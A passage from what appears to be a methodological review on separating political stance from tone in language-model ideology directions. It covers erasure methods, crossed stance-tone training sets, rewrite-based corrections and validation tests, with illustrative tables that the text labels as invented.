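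They argue for hiding the attribute within each class of the main task, and adapted LEACE to do this in a method called TC-LEACE. In the illustration, cheerful and angry texts differ by 2v on both sides, so this method erases v and leaves only stance. A text's side could still make it more likely to be angry, but the activation would reveal nothing more about its tone.

Their experiments used images. In photographs of faces, attributes remained detectable within task classes after LEACE for all four models tested. In the chest X-ray experiment, the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the attribute to hide was a chest tube. TC-LEACE recovered most of the accuracy that linear classifiers had lost under LEACE, and its leakage stayed within a preset margin of LEACE's.

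Ravfogel and colleagues had already suggested a similar refinement, training each round's classifier on examples from one randomly chosen class of the main task. For ideology, that would mean training the tone classifier on only left-wing or only right-wing texts in each round.

*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) expresses LEACE and its successor SPLINCE as two sets of constraints. Both eliminate the covariance between the activations and the unwanted attribute, but SPLINCE also preserves the activations' covariance with the main label to protect accuracy on the main task. For a left–right label, that covariance points along the mean-difference direction. A mean-difference ideology direction fitted after SPLINCE would therefore be the same as before, including its tone component, and steering with it would make the model's output just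 as angry.

The table compares the erasure methods on the 70/40 illustration. Its last column gives what a stance score could still contain, up to scale.

| Method | Condition it imposes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative nullspace projection | No new linear classifier for tone beats guessing | Nothing |
| Projecting out the mean difference | Cheerful and angry texts have the same average | s + 0.3t |
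| LEACE | The same, with the smallest change to activations | s + 0.3t |
| SPLINCE | The same, with the difference between left and right averages unchanged | s + 0.3t |
| TC-LEACE | Cheerful and angry texts have the same average within each side | s |

### Nonlinear traces

The neural network that recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy used information that linear methods don't remove. This is a serious problem for erasure because the later layers of a language model are also nonlinear and might recover tone in the same way.

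Nonlinear dependence is less of a problem for a linear ideology score, but the score can still depend on toxicity without being correlated with it. If strong partisans on both sides are ruder than moderates, as Frimer and colleagues found in Congress, rude texts will have more extreme scores in both directions than polite texts, even though the two groups have the same average. Some of that dependence is real, so a researcher shouldn't try to remove all of it.

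*Shielded Representations* (2023) replaces the linear classifier in nullspace projection with a neural network. Each step moves every activation along the network's gradient towards the surface where the network's output doesn't favour any class. The movement differs from text to text, so the method doesn't delete whole dimensions, but it also doesn't produce a single edited direction for scoring or steering. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that preventing every nonlinear method from recovering an attribute, without destroying other information, is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

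### Finding unwanted components without labels

All these methods need labels for the nuisance attribute. Sparse autoencoders, which Tam used to inspect an ideology direction, can suggest components that nobody thought to label. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, trained them on the differences that make up a mean-difference direction:

1. Record the activation of every token in two contrasting sets of responses.
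2. Match each activation in the first set with its most similar counterpart in the second, and subtract.
3. Train a small sparse autoencoder on these differences, with a dictionary of 16 vectors, of which about four are active at a time.
4. Steer a model with each vector, and have a language model describe what changed.

Hiramatsu and colleagues compared biomedical answers with general ones in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The mean-difference direction had a mixture of effects, while individual vectors had narrower effects, such as medical treatment or the language of research studies. They also tested a contrast about safety. Across the two contrasts, the vectors they kept had more consistent effects than the mean difference in seven of eight combinations of dataset, model and layer. Part of this advantage came from selecting good vectors, since selecting among random differences also helped.

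They also found that one mean-difference direction contained a component that worked against the behaviour the direction was supposed to produce. Projecting out that component with the one-direction formula strengthened the behaviour at the earlier of the two layers tested in each model, but had little or no effect at the later one.

Singular value decomposition, a simpler method that finds the directions along which the differences are largest, gave more consistent vectors than the autoencoder in five of the eight combinations. But a larger autoencoder dictionary produced more specific concepts, while taking more singular vectors did not. The autoencoder's vectors also depend on its random starting point and dictionary size, so they aren't the only possible decomposition. Language models did all the interpreting, without human checks.

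Hiramatsu and colleagues discard vectors that language-model judges consider irrelevant to the dataset's subject. An ideology researcher would need to change this selection step, because in political text the discarded vectors might include those for anger or formality, which are the ones to project out. Tam's dictionary already contains a candidate, the feature for high-conflict rhetoric. None of the four main studies of ideology directions projected out a tone direction, so the evidence on how removal works in practice comes from studies of other attributes.

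### Removing too much

Two directions may share a component that is necessary to both. Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, fitted mean-difference directions for anger, happiness, surprise and sadness in Moshi, a model that listens and speaks at the same time. The first three were similar. When Kuli steered the model towards anger or surprise, an automatic emotion classifier was more likely to label the speech as happy. The mean differences mostly captured what the three emotions had in common, although a probe could distinguish them from the activations with up to 68% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing.

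Kuli then estimated the shared component and projected out half or all of it. The table shows the classifier's average probability for the intended emotion.

| Intended emotion | None removed | Half removed | All removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.184 | 0.288 | 0.016 |
| Happiness | 0.503 | 0.510 | 0.205 |
| Surprise | 0.139 | 0.044 | 0.031 |
| Sadness | 0.647 | 0.644 | 0.701 |

Removing half the component made anger more likely than happiness when anger was the target. Removing all of it left almost no anger, probably because the shared component included something a voice needs to sound angry. Full removal also turned the anger and happiness directions from similar (a cosine of 0.69) to opposed (−0.56). Surprise only got worse. Sadness, which had little of the shared component, hardly changed, so the changes in anger were not just a general effect of editing the vectors.

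This was tested on one speech model, without human listeners, but the same could happen with ideology. If hostility to the other side is part of what separates left from right in a model, projecting the whole toxicity component out of an ideology direction may leave a direction that has no steering effect. A researcher can instead remove part of the component by multiplying the subtracted term by a number between 0 and 1. The geometry doesn't determine that number, so choosing it requires outside ratings of stance and tone.

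In Kuli's results, when the emotion directions came from recordings of the same ten speakers, about a third of their apparent similarity was due to the shared voices. An ideology direction and a tone direction fitted to the same politicians' tweets could look similar for the same reason, and projection would then remove information about the politicians. Fitting the two directions to tweets by different authors avoids this.

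Removing one attribute can also disturb others. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tried four ways of reducing stereotypes about gender, race, religion or profession in ten language models. Two of the methods projected a bias direction out of the activations, one at a single layer and the other at the last five. The four methods sometimes reduced the bias they targeted, but they often increased another or made the models less coherent. The projection methods may have done worse because Chand and colleagues computed each direction from the final layer and also removed it at earlier ones, where the same vector could represent something else. Researchers should compute a tone direction from the layer where they intend to remove it.

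## Can the training texts be built so that tone and position vary independently?

Projecting tone out of a finished ideology direction can also remove stance. A researcher can avoid this by fitting the direction to a crossed set, in which every stance appears equally often in every tone. Stance and tone are then uncorrelated, so the mean difference between stances does not reflect tone. Most collections contain few texts for some combinations of stance and tone, so the researcher has to write more of them. None of the four main studies of ideology directions used a crossed set.

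### Writing a crossed set

The texts should cover issues on which left and right disagree, with each side proposing the change about half the time. If every issue were like rent caps, which the left tends to support, the left-wing texts would all argue for a proposal and the right-wing texts would all argue against it. The direction might then separate approval from disapproval rather than left from right.

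ProbVAA is one possible starting point. It contains 239 policy statements from voting advice applications, along with paraphrases that keep their meaning and rewrites that reverse it. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) extends it with controlled changes of wording, such as turning active sentences into passive ones. A researcher would still need to add versions of the statements in different tones.

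Combining two stances, two tones (positive and negative), two styles (formal and informal) and two manners (civil and hostile) gives 16 texts per issue. Texts that are both formal and hostile are easy to write, as in "The members who drafted this bill have shown contempt for our children." Texts that are both positive and hostile are harder to write and tend to become gloating, as in "Great news, the bill is dead, and the clowns who wrote it can go home."

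All versions should have the same length and layout. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) found that a probe could perfectly separate different kinds of reasoning task from input format alone.

Raters then need to check stance and tone separately, as they did for Mohammad and colleagues' tweets. One group judges which side the writer is on, and another judges the tone without seeing the policy. If a version's stance has changed, the researcher should replace it or drop every version for that issue, because dropping one text leaves unequal numbers of texts across the combinations of stance and tone.

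Here is an invented set about school vouchers, which let parents spend public money on private schools. In American politics, the right mostly supports vouchers.

| | Positive tone | Negative tone |
|---|---|---|
| Against vouchers (left) | "Our public schools are wonderful, and I'm proud that this state keeps its money in them." | "Vouchers are a disgrace, and I'm furious that this state might take money from public schools." |
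| For vouchers (right) | "Vouchers are wonderful, and I'm proud that this state might let parents choose a school." | "Our public schools are a disgrace, and I'm furious that this state won't let parents choose another." |

The texts on both sides use the same words for praise and anger, so those words don't predict stance. But only the left-wing texts mention money, and only the right-wing texts mention parents choosing. To separate each side's position from its favourite arguments, we would also need versions of the texts with the arguments swapped.

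### Why equal cells remove tone from the mean difference

In the running illustration, an activation is h = su + tv, where s is the side and t the tone. With 70% of the right-wing texts and 40% of the left-wing ones negative, the mean difference was 2u − 0.6v. With equal numbers in all four cells, it becomes:

μ_R = ½(u + v) + ½(u − v) = u

μ_L = ½(−u + v) + ½(−u − v) = −u

d = μ_R − μ_L = 2u

The tone term vanishes, so the cosine with the stance axis is 1.

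For this, the two sides only need the same share of negative texts, so 70% on each would do. An even split within each side also removes anything that depends on the combination of side and tone. In the voucher table, the angry left-wing text and the cheerful right-wing one open with vouchers, while the other two open with public schools. Suppose the model stores that subject along a third axis, w:

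h = su + tv + st·w

| Training texts | Mean difference |
|---|---|
| 70% negative on the right, 40% on the left | 2u − 0.6v − 0.2w |
| 70% negative on both sides | 2u − 0.8w |
| Negative texts only | 2u − 2w |
| Equal numbers in all four cells | 2u |

A direction fitted only to the negative texts would score any mention of public schools as right-wing, because the angry right-wing texts attack them.

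Tone also has to be equally strong on both sides. Suppose the angry left-wing versions are only 60% as negative as the angry right-wing ones. The mean difference is then 2u − 0.2v, and if v is three times as long as u, the cosine between this difference and the stance direction u falls to 0.96. Raters should therefore judge how negative each text is, not just whether it is negative.

Using equal numbers of texts for each combination of tone and position keeps tone out of a mean difference more reliably than out of a probe, because a widest-margin probe can still use tone if tone happens to separate the texts nearest the boundary.

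Balanced training texts also don't guarantee a direction that works on other subjects. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) used the same 2 × 2 design to separate whether a model's answer is correct from whether the model judges it correct when asked. The two usually agree, so a direction meant to capture correctness may instead capture the model's judgement of its own answer.

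Lu fitted directions in four models on either maths or film questions, then tested them on answers to the other kind of question where correctness and the model's self-judgement conflicted. The ordinary mean-difference direction between correct and incorrect answers followed self-judgement in all eight comparisons. Lu also fitted a correctness direction that weighted the four combinations of correctness and self-judgement equally. Its estimated accuracy at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones was still below chance in every transfer, while the equivalent self-judgement direction transferred above chance. An ideology direction fitted to crossed texts about vouchers could likewise fail on immigration, so the training texts should cover many issues.

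### Using existing texts instead

Reweighting makes the four cells count equally without requiring new texts. In the 70/40 illustration with 100 texts per side, each of the 30 positive right-wing texts would count 1.67 times and each of the 70 negative ones 0.71 times. This loses little precision, since the 100 weighted texts give about as much precision as 84 unweighted ones. But if 95 of the 100 were negative, the five positive texts would get half the total weight, and the group would give only about as much precision as 19 unweighted texts.

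Reweighting can only balance the tone that the labels capture. In the illustration, if 20% of the tone labels are wrong at random, reweighting removes only a third of the tone component, the same as joint regression with equally noisy labels.

Researchers can match texts by pairing left-wing texts with right-wing ones of similar tone, and preferably similar topic and length, and discarding the rest. The rarest combination of tone and position limits how many texts remain. Only 494 of Bestvater and Monroe's 19,612 tweets about the Women's March were positive in tone but opposed to the march, so four equal groups, one for each combination, could include at most 1,976 tweets. The matched texts can still differ in any property that the researcher didn't match on.

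Training within one tone band, such as neutral texts only, is simpler still. However, neutral texts may express little stance, and they don't show how the direction behaves on angry texts. If the band contains only angry texts, the two sides can still differ in what they are angry about, as the w term shows.

Reweighting, matching and tone bands all adjust for tone, so they can create new correlations if ideology affects tone. In the earlier example of rude texts from government and opposition, comparing texts of equal rudeness made opposition words look left-wing.

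If the training texts come equally from before and after the parties swap government and opposition, each party attacks and defends about equally often. This balances the tone that comes from being in or out of power, and it requires no tone labels. It doesn't remove differences in manner that a party keeps in both roles, and each period adds its own events and names.

Prompts that vary only a lawmaker's name keep the wording constant, but what the model associates with each name still varies. The resulting direction may also be partly specific to the prompt template. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) examines directions that separate text framed as a test from text framed as real use. With one pair of framings, a single item gave almost the same direction as the full set (cosine 0.99), but directions from different pairs of framings had a cosine of only 0.37.

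The contrast in that study came from the framing itself, but in Kim and colleagues' prompts it comes from the name, so changing the template may matter less for ideology. But agreement across 552 names in one template is not evidence that another template would give the same direction. Using several templates would be an easy precaution.

### Subtracting the score of a rewrite

Li and colleagues propose a method called counterfactual neutralization, which corrects the score and leaves the training texts alone. A language model rewrites a text to remove its stance and keep everything else, and the researcher subtracts the rewrite's score from the original's:

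Ĉ = f(e_obs) − f(e_base)

Here e_obs represents the original text, e_base represents the rewrite, and f is the scoring function. If f is linear, anything the two texts share cancels.

The method could work even with the uncorrected direction from the illustration, which gives a text the score 2s − 5.4t. The angry left-wing text about vouchers scores +3.4, which puts it on the wrong side. The corrected score depends on how much of the anger survives in the rewrite:

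| Invented rewrite | Anger kept | Score of rewrite | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm furious about how this state is handling vouchers." | All | +5.4 | −2.0 |
| "I'm unhappy with how this state is handling vouchers." | Half | +2.7 | +0.7 |
| "This state is considering vouchers." | None | 0 | +3.4 |

The text ends up on the left only if the rewrite keeps more than 63% of the anger. This is hard to achieve because people are usually angry about something in particular, and removing the stance tends to remove the reason for the anger.

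Li and colleagues did not test the method. Their worked example on gratitude examined only the score's stability and its overlap with nuisance variables. They also suggest the opposite edit, which gives every text a neutral tone and keeps its stance. Another suggestion is to replace names with placeholders so that the score can't depend on them. Placeholders would also hide which politicians a text attacks, so they are unsuitable when that hostility is part of what the researcher wants to measure.

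The closest test concerns reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training in place of a human judge. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied which properties of a text affect these scores. They built a test case around a property that should have no effect, whether a film review begins with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that did, and GPT-4o then rewrote every review to switch its opening from a vowel to a consonant or the reverse. GPT-4o also corrected the typos, which raised one review's score from −7.6 to −5.6. Comparing originals with rewrites therefore made a vowel opening appear to lower the score, and the error grew with the number of typos.

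Reber and colleagues fixed this with a second rewrite, in which GPT-4o changed the opening letter back. They then compared the two rewrites, neither of which contained the typos. The estimated effect was close to zero however many typos they had added.

In another test, they used positive and negative reviews to measure how much a review's length affected a sentiment classifier's score, which should hardly depend on length. As they resampled the reviews to make length and positive sentiment more correlated, the simple difference in score between long and short reviews changed a lot. The single-rewrite estimate moved away from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed stable.

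The equivalent for ideology would be to neutralize a text, have the model restore the stance, and subtract the first rewrite's score from the second's. If neutralizing calms the text and restoring the stance leaves it calm, the two rewrites differ only in stance. Reber and colleagues prove that double rewriting is unbiased if the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and have a separate, additive effect on the score.

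The first condition may not hold for political texts. He et al. found that models wrote with more negative emotion when asked for a conservative view, so a model might also restore anger when it restores a conservative stance, but not when it restores a liberal one. The restored stance could also be weaker or more stereotyped than the original.

### What model rewriting changes

Language models often change more of a text than they are asked to. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars. One student wrote that the perks did not outweigh the cons, so America was perhaps not ready. Claude Haiku, told to correct only the grammar, wrote instead that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but kept the student's conclusion. The researchers concluded from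 a qualitative reading of the edits that the models tended to move essays towards supporting self-driving cars.

In another experiment, people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. The share of neutral essays was 69% higher among people who had GPT-4o mini generate much of the text than among people without a model. Participants with access chose how much to use it, so those without a firm opinion may have relied on it more.

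The edits to the student essays also changed their style. General revisions cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and increased positive language by 37% to 54% and negative language by 24% to 38%. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56%. Human revisions typically changed such categories by less than 5%.

Rewriting texts with a language model doesn't change their tone consistently enough for a fixed correction. In *CLEAR* (2025), models that rewrote arguments made a German collection much more positive but the English ones less so. They also shortened the texts by about 5% to 37% on average.

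Rewriting can change a text's apparent politics. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, trained classifiers to predict party affiliation from original texts, then applied them to versions polished by GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B or Gemini Pro. The classifiers' average F-score fell from 0.66 to 0.59 (random baseline 0.49), and they labelled more authors as Democrats, including authors who were Republicans. The rewrites also made authors seem to have stronger moral concerns.

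Sourati and colleagues say that rewriting preserved the core meaning, because 87% of the similarity scores between original and rewritten texts were above 0.95. This is weak evidence that stance was preserved, since texts with opposite stances can also have very similar sentence embeddings, so human raters still need to check stance. If an ideology direction responds to rewriting as these classifiers did, subtracting the score of a single neutralized rewrite would make every text look too right-wing.

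Traces of rewriting cancel in a mean difference if they are equally common and equally strong on both sides. They may not cancel if a researcher uses a model only to fill the gaps. In the 70/40 illustration with 100 texts per side, adding 40 cheerful rewrites on the right and 20 angry ones on the left balances the tone. But 29% of the right-wing texts are then model-written, compared with 17% of the left-wing ones, so the direction would include the model's style as a right-wing feature. Passing every text through the same number of rewrites would reduce this problem.

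Hu and colleagues avoided this imbalance because GPT-4o wrote both sides of every pair. Their published examples are all polite commentary in full sentences, without slang. The left-leaning statement about an anti-abortion march opens by acknowledging that many people care passionately about the unborn. A direction learned from texts like these can't link rudeness to one side, but the texts also don't show how it will score a rude tweet.

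### Are crossed texts too unusual?

Some combinations of tone and position are rare in ordinary text. Positive tweets opposing the Women's March, for example, made up only 2.5% of that collection.

Polite extremism is probably more common than people assume. Frimer and colleagues found that strong partisans in Congress were ruder than moderates, but most tweets from Congress were still fairly polite. A member with an extreme voting record who writes politely is therefore a realistic case, at least in that setting.

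Rare combinations cause more difficulty if the model represents them unusually. It might represent a courteous proposal to abolish all private schools as something like satire or an academic essay, and the simple sum su + tv would then be wrong. Equal cells give the average effect of stance across the two tones, which may differ from its effect in the tone that dominates a real collection. In the example with a w axis, if 90% of the texts on both sides are negative, the average difference between left and right texts of the same tone is 2u − 1.6w, rather than the 2u that equal cells give. Reber and colleagues similarly point out that, in reward models, an attribute's effect among texts that have it can differ substantially from its effect among texts that lack it.

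A direction from a crossed set may therefore classify texts on an angry platform less accurately than one fitted to that platform. Part of this loss would be intended, because crossing is meant to make the direction ignore tone and what each side happens to be angry about. Another part would come from artificial writing. A researcher can reduce it by filling the rare cells with real texts where they exist, such as courteous floor speeches by legislators with extreme voting records. Both sides' texts then need the same mix of speeches and tweets, or the platform will correlate with ideology.

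## How can one test whether the remaining direction still tracks stance?

An ideology direction with its tone removed may track stance, party, leftover tone or very little. Six tests help tell these apart. Four score texts or speakers, and two change the model's activations while it writes. None of the four main studies of ideology directions ran the crossed test or the role-reversal test, which are described first.

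### Held-out crossed texts

The most direct test is to score a crossed set that was not used to fit the direction and report results separately for each combination of stance and tone, because overall accuracy can hide errors concentrated in some combinations. In the running illustration, whose numbers are all invented, the uncorrected direction with a threshold at zero classifies 65% of the collection correctly but misclassifies every text whose tone differs from its side's usual tone. The corrected direction in the table comes from projection and gives scores of s + 0.3t.

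| Text | Share of its side | Uncorrected score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| right-wing, negative tone | 70% | +7.4 (correct) | +0.7 (correct) |
| left-wing, positive tone | 60% | −7.4 (correct) | −0.7 (correct) |
| right-wing, positive tone | 30% | −3.4 (wrong) | +1.3 (correct) |
| left-wing, negative tone | 40% | +3.4 (wrong) | −1.3 (correct) |

An AUC over the whole collection makes the problem harder to see. The uncorrected direction has an AUC of 0.88 here because a right-wing text fails to outscore a left-wing one only when the right-wing text is cheerful and the left-wing one is angry, which happens in 30% × 40% = 12% of pairs. Even with equal numbers of texts in all four cells, the AUC would be 0.75. A test should therefore report the AUC for cheerful right-wing texts against angry left-wing ones, which is 0 for the uncorrected direction and 1 for the corrected one.

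The corrected score can be perfectly accurate in all four cells and still depend partly on tone. Changing the side moves the score by 2 and changing the tone moves it by 0.6, so tone has 30% as much effect as stance. A moderate text can therefore be misclassified. For example, an angry text only a fifth as right-wing as the other right-wing texts (s = 0.2) would score 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, which places it on the left. The test set should include moderate texts, and the researcher should report the size of the tone effect as well as the accuracy.

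The threshold can also mislead, because zero may not mean the same thing for different kinds of text. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) reused the direction fitted to tweets in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Republican tweets averaged 0.080 and Democratic tweets −0.086, while 84 sentence openings, on subjects from abortion to cooking steak, averaged 0.169. The average opening therefore scored further right than the average Republican tweet, yet Tam describes the model's completions as balanced. Comparing matched texts with each other avoids this problem.

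A crossed set only tests the attributes that its writers crossed, so a direction that reads each side's favourite arguments could still pass.

### Role reversal

A researcher can fit the direction to texts from a period when one party governs and test it on texts from a period when the other governs, as Hirst and colleagues did with word counts in Canada. The direction passes if it is about as accurate across the change of government as on new speakers within one period.

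In the illustration, suppose the parties swap tone when they swap roles, so that 40% of the right-wing texts and 70% of the left-wing ones are negative. The uncorrected direction would classify 40% of the right-wing texts and 30% of the left-wing ones correctly, or 35% overall. The corrected direction would still classify all of them correctly. Accuracy well below chance is more informative than accuracy near chance because it suggests that the cue reversed, whereas a cue that stopped working would produce accuracy near chance.

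Tam's congressional tweets cover Trump's first term and part of Biden's, so they would allow such a test. Tam's second paper describes two of the probe's strong Republican markers, features 9036 and 27699, as anti-Biden attack rhetoric and Republican opposition framing. Either feature could partly reflect who was president, which strengthens the case for the test.

Accuracy could also drop because issues and names change along with governments. To check for this, one can compare the drop with that over a similar gap with no change of president, such as fitting on 2017–2018 and testing on 2019–2020. If accuracy falls much further across the change of president, the change in roles is the more likely cause. The comparison isn't perfect, since Democrats took control of the House in January 2019. The same members also shouldn't appear in both the training and the test data.

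Role reversal can't detect a manner that a party keeps in both roles, such as constant rudeness.

### Unseen issues

A direction that tracks a general left–right pattern should work on issues absent from its training texts. One can test this by leaving out one issue at a time. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), which concerns models' preferences and not ideology, trained a probe on 13 topics and tested it on the fourteenth, repeating this for every topic. It also trained a second probe on embeddings from a separate text encoder, to see how much a good description of the text could predict without the model's activations. The probe on activations did better, and its lead was larger on unseen topics. An ideology direction should likewise beat an embedding baseline on the issue left out.

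A serious weakness of this test is that a direction can pass it by tracking tone, which carries over easily between issues. If right-wing texts are angrier about guns, taxes and schools alike, a direction that tracks only anger will transfer to all three. The uncorrected direction in the illustration would score 65% on any new issue with the same 70/40 pattern. Hu and colleagues found that plain left–right directions still gave seemingly decent results on statements from other sources, even though they thought these directions could mix several concepts. Stance and tone therefore need to be crossed in texts on the held-out issue too.

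There is some evidence that models store both general and issue-specific political information. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, studied why training a model to lean right on one topic also moves it right on others. They worked with individual neurons in the feed-forward part of each layer, which processes each token separately, and not with directions. Their method had three steps:

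1. Fine-tune a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of a model on each of six topics: crime, economy, gender, immigration, race and science.
2. For each topic, find the neurons whose activations differ most between the two versions.
3. Call a neuron general if it passes the threshold on all six topics. Call the rest topic-specific.

About 4.35% of the neurons were general and about 0.65% were topic-specific. The researchers then copied activations from a right-leaning version of the model into the original while it generated text. Copying the general neurons' activations moved Llama 3.1 8B to the right on all the topics, while copying those of the neurons for one topic moved it mainly on that topic.

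In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues froze the general neurons during fine-tuning. In Llama 3.1 8B, their measure of how far stance shifted on the other topics fell from 0.63 to 0.42, averaged over the six training topics. Freezing randomly chosen neurons didn't reduce the shift (0.69). They report a 20.6% reduction, which appears to be the 0.21 drop written as a percentage. Relative to the starting value, the reduction is about a third.

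These results show that something political is shared across topics, but they don't show that it is only stance. GPT-4o-mini rated whether each response leaned left or right, but nobody rated tone. If the right-leaning training answers were more cautious or more indignant on every topic, the neurons that track that tone would also count as general. The selection used squared differences, which discard the sign, so a neuron could qualify even if its activation rose with right-wing answers about crime and fell with right-wing answers about race.

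### Another legislature

In a 2026 Brown University thesis, *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Nourji applied Kim and colleagues' method to 695 members of the European Parliament who served between 1999 and 2004, using left–right scores estimated from their votes as labels. Nourji also repeated the American analysis for four Congresses, three of them from the same years as the European data. As a control, Nourji prompted the model to reverse the letters of American names, a task with no political content. The table gives the correlation for the best attention head in each case.

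| | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress, 2019–2021 | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
| US Congress, three terms, 1999–2005 | 0.828–0.839 | 0.866–0.874 | 0.798–0.813 |
| European Parliament, 1999–2004 | 0.415 | 0.667 | 0.458 |
| US names, letter-reversal task | 0.771 | 0.682 | 0.692 |

Nourji suggests that the European result is weaker because the models have read less about these politicians, much of the text about them is not in English, and the European left–right axis may differ from the American one. The age of the European data doesn't explain the difference, because the American correlations from the same years are nearly as high as the recent ones.

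The letter-reversal result is more direct evidence about tone. A model that is about to write a politician's name backwards is unlikely to be preparing an angry or cheerful statement, yet its activations still predict the politician's ideology fairly well. Much of the signal must therefore come from what the model associates with the name, so the direction is less likely to depend mainly on the tone of an upcoming statement. However, those associations could include a reputation for anger.

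Nourji also ranked all the heads by how well they predicted ideology. The American and European rankings correlated with each other at 0.85 to 0.92, but with the ranking from the letter-reversal task at only 0.48 to 0.62. Nourji takes this as evidence of a partly shared structure for political ideology. But the same heads might also be the best at predicting a politician's age or fame whenever the prompt asks for a statement. One could test this by keeping the political prompt and using the heads to predict a non-political label.

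Nourji fitted new probes for each legislature, so this is not a transfer test either. Two probes on the same head can point in quite different directions. To test transfer, a researcher would apply the American direction unchanged to the Europeans, as Kim and colleagues did with foreign parties.

### Order within parties

If a direction tracks ideology and not just party, it should also rank members of the same party by ideology. The correlation across all members is a poor test of this because most of it comes from the difference between the parties. The following arithmetic shows how much, assuming that the two parties are equally large and don't overlap in either their true or their predicted positions.

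1. Give every lawmaker a rank between 0 and 1. Evenly spread ranks have a variance of 1/12.
2. The parties' average ranks are 1/4 and 3/4, each 1/4 from the middle. The variance between parties is therefore 1/16, which is three quarters of 1/12.
3. Within a party the ranks cover half the scale, so their variance is 1/48, the remaining quarter.
4. The predictions divide in the same way. They agree perfectly about the difference between parties and correlate at r within parties, where r is the average for the two.

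The overall rank correlation is then

ρ = 0.75 + 0.25r

A probe that separated the parties perfectly but ordered their members at random would have a correlation of 0.75. The earlier figure of about 0.87 for party alone assumed that everyone in a party receives the same predicted value. Random differences within a party add noise, which lowers the correlation. A probe can therefore have a lower overall correlation than the party label and still contain information about order within parties.

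Applied to the results of Kim and colleagues, the formula gives these values:

| Model | Best head | Implied r | Best 32 heads | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.846 | 0.38 | 0.864 | 0.46 |
| Llama 2 | 0.854 | 0.42 | 0.870 | 0.48 |
| Vicuna | 0.861 | 0.44 | 0.885 | 0.54 |

These values are inferred, because the study's appendix reports correlations and explained variance only for all lawmakers together. Slightly unequal party sizes would hardly change them. If the probes placed some Democrats among the Republicans, or the reverse, the implied r would be higher, since the order within parties would have to make up for the mistakes. The assumption that the probes separate the parties perfectly clearly fails for two of Nourji's letter-reversal results, 0.682 and 0.692, which are below the 0.75 that such separation would give even with a random order inside each party.

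An r of 0.42 would be worthwhile but modest, accounting for about 17% of the variance in ranks within a party. It is also an average, so the correlation could be 0.42 in both parties, or 0.83 in one and almost zero in the other. Such a split is plausible, since *Multinomial Inverse Regression for Text Analysis* (2010) compared the language of members of Congress with their constituents' vote share for George W. Bush in 2004 and concluded that the relationship appeared to depend on party. Nourji's thesis calls for analyses that control for party. *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions* (2023) provides a precedent for reporting them, comparing its ideology scores with human ratings of senators both overall and by party.

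A good result within parties rules out a direction that tracks only the party label, but not one that tracks tone. Strong partisans in Congress are ruder than moderates, so a direction that associated rudeness with the right would order Republicans roughly correctly and Democrats wrongly. This is another reason to report the two parties separately. Fame could have a similar effect if a model has more information about the outspoken members.

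### Steering with separate ratings of stance and tone

The tests so far concern scores. To test whether the direction influences what a model writes, a researcher can steer the model along it and have people rate the texts without knowing how the model was steered. One group should rate the position on the issue and another the tone. Kim and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a single rating of the writer's political ideology, which either position or tone could affect.

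One of their examples suggests that steering can change stance without a matching change in tone. Without steering, Llama 2 called same-sex marriage a fundamental human right. When the researchers steered it to the right in only the early and middle layers, it courteously took the opposite position, writing that everyone deserves dignity and respect but that marriage should be only between a man and a woman. When they steered more layers at the same strength, it wrote both that everybody should be able to marry a person of their choice regardless of gender and that marriage should be between a man and a woman. A single rating of ideology would not reveal this contradiction.

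The results need comparing with random directions and with a pure sentiment direction, all scaled to the same length as the ideology direction. The sentiment direction shows how far stance appears to move when a text merely becomes angrier, whether because the model links anger with one side or because the raters do. Here is an invented set of results, on seven-point scales:

| Steering with | Change in rated stance | Change in rated negativity |
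|---|---|---|
| Random directions, on average | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Sentiment direction | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Ideology direction that passes | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Ideology direction that fails | 0.4 | 1.4 |

The sentiment direction shifts apparent stance by 0.2 points for each point of negativity it adds. At that rate, the change in tone would account for 0.28 points of the 0.4-point stance shift from the failing ideology direction, but only 0.04 points of the 1.2-point shift from the passing one.

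Random directions may be too easy a control. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) reports that Llama responded selectively to the steering direction for its task, but Qwen responded to several structured directions of the same size. For ideology, a structured control could be a direction fitted to another contrast in political text, such as text about taxes versus text about immigration.

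Each issue also needs prompts in both sides' vocabulary, because wording affects the stance a model expresses. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models and found that their stance moved by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale when a question used one side's contested terms instead of the other's. Building one side's premise into the question moved it by 1.14 points. A researcher who steers a model using prompts worded only in liberal terms could easily misjudge the effect of steering.

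Automatic raters may also be more reliable on some issues than on others. When *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) validated its stance classifiers, precision ranged from 85% for expanding environmental protection to 69% for law and order. A check on a small mixed sample, such as the 21 texts Kim and colleagues used, can't show how reliable a rater is on each issue.

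### Why successful steering is not enough

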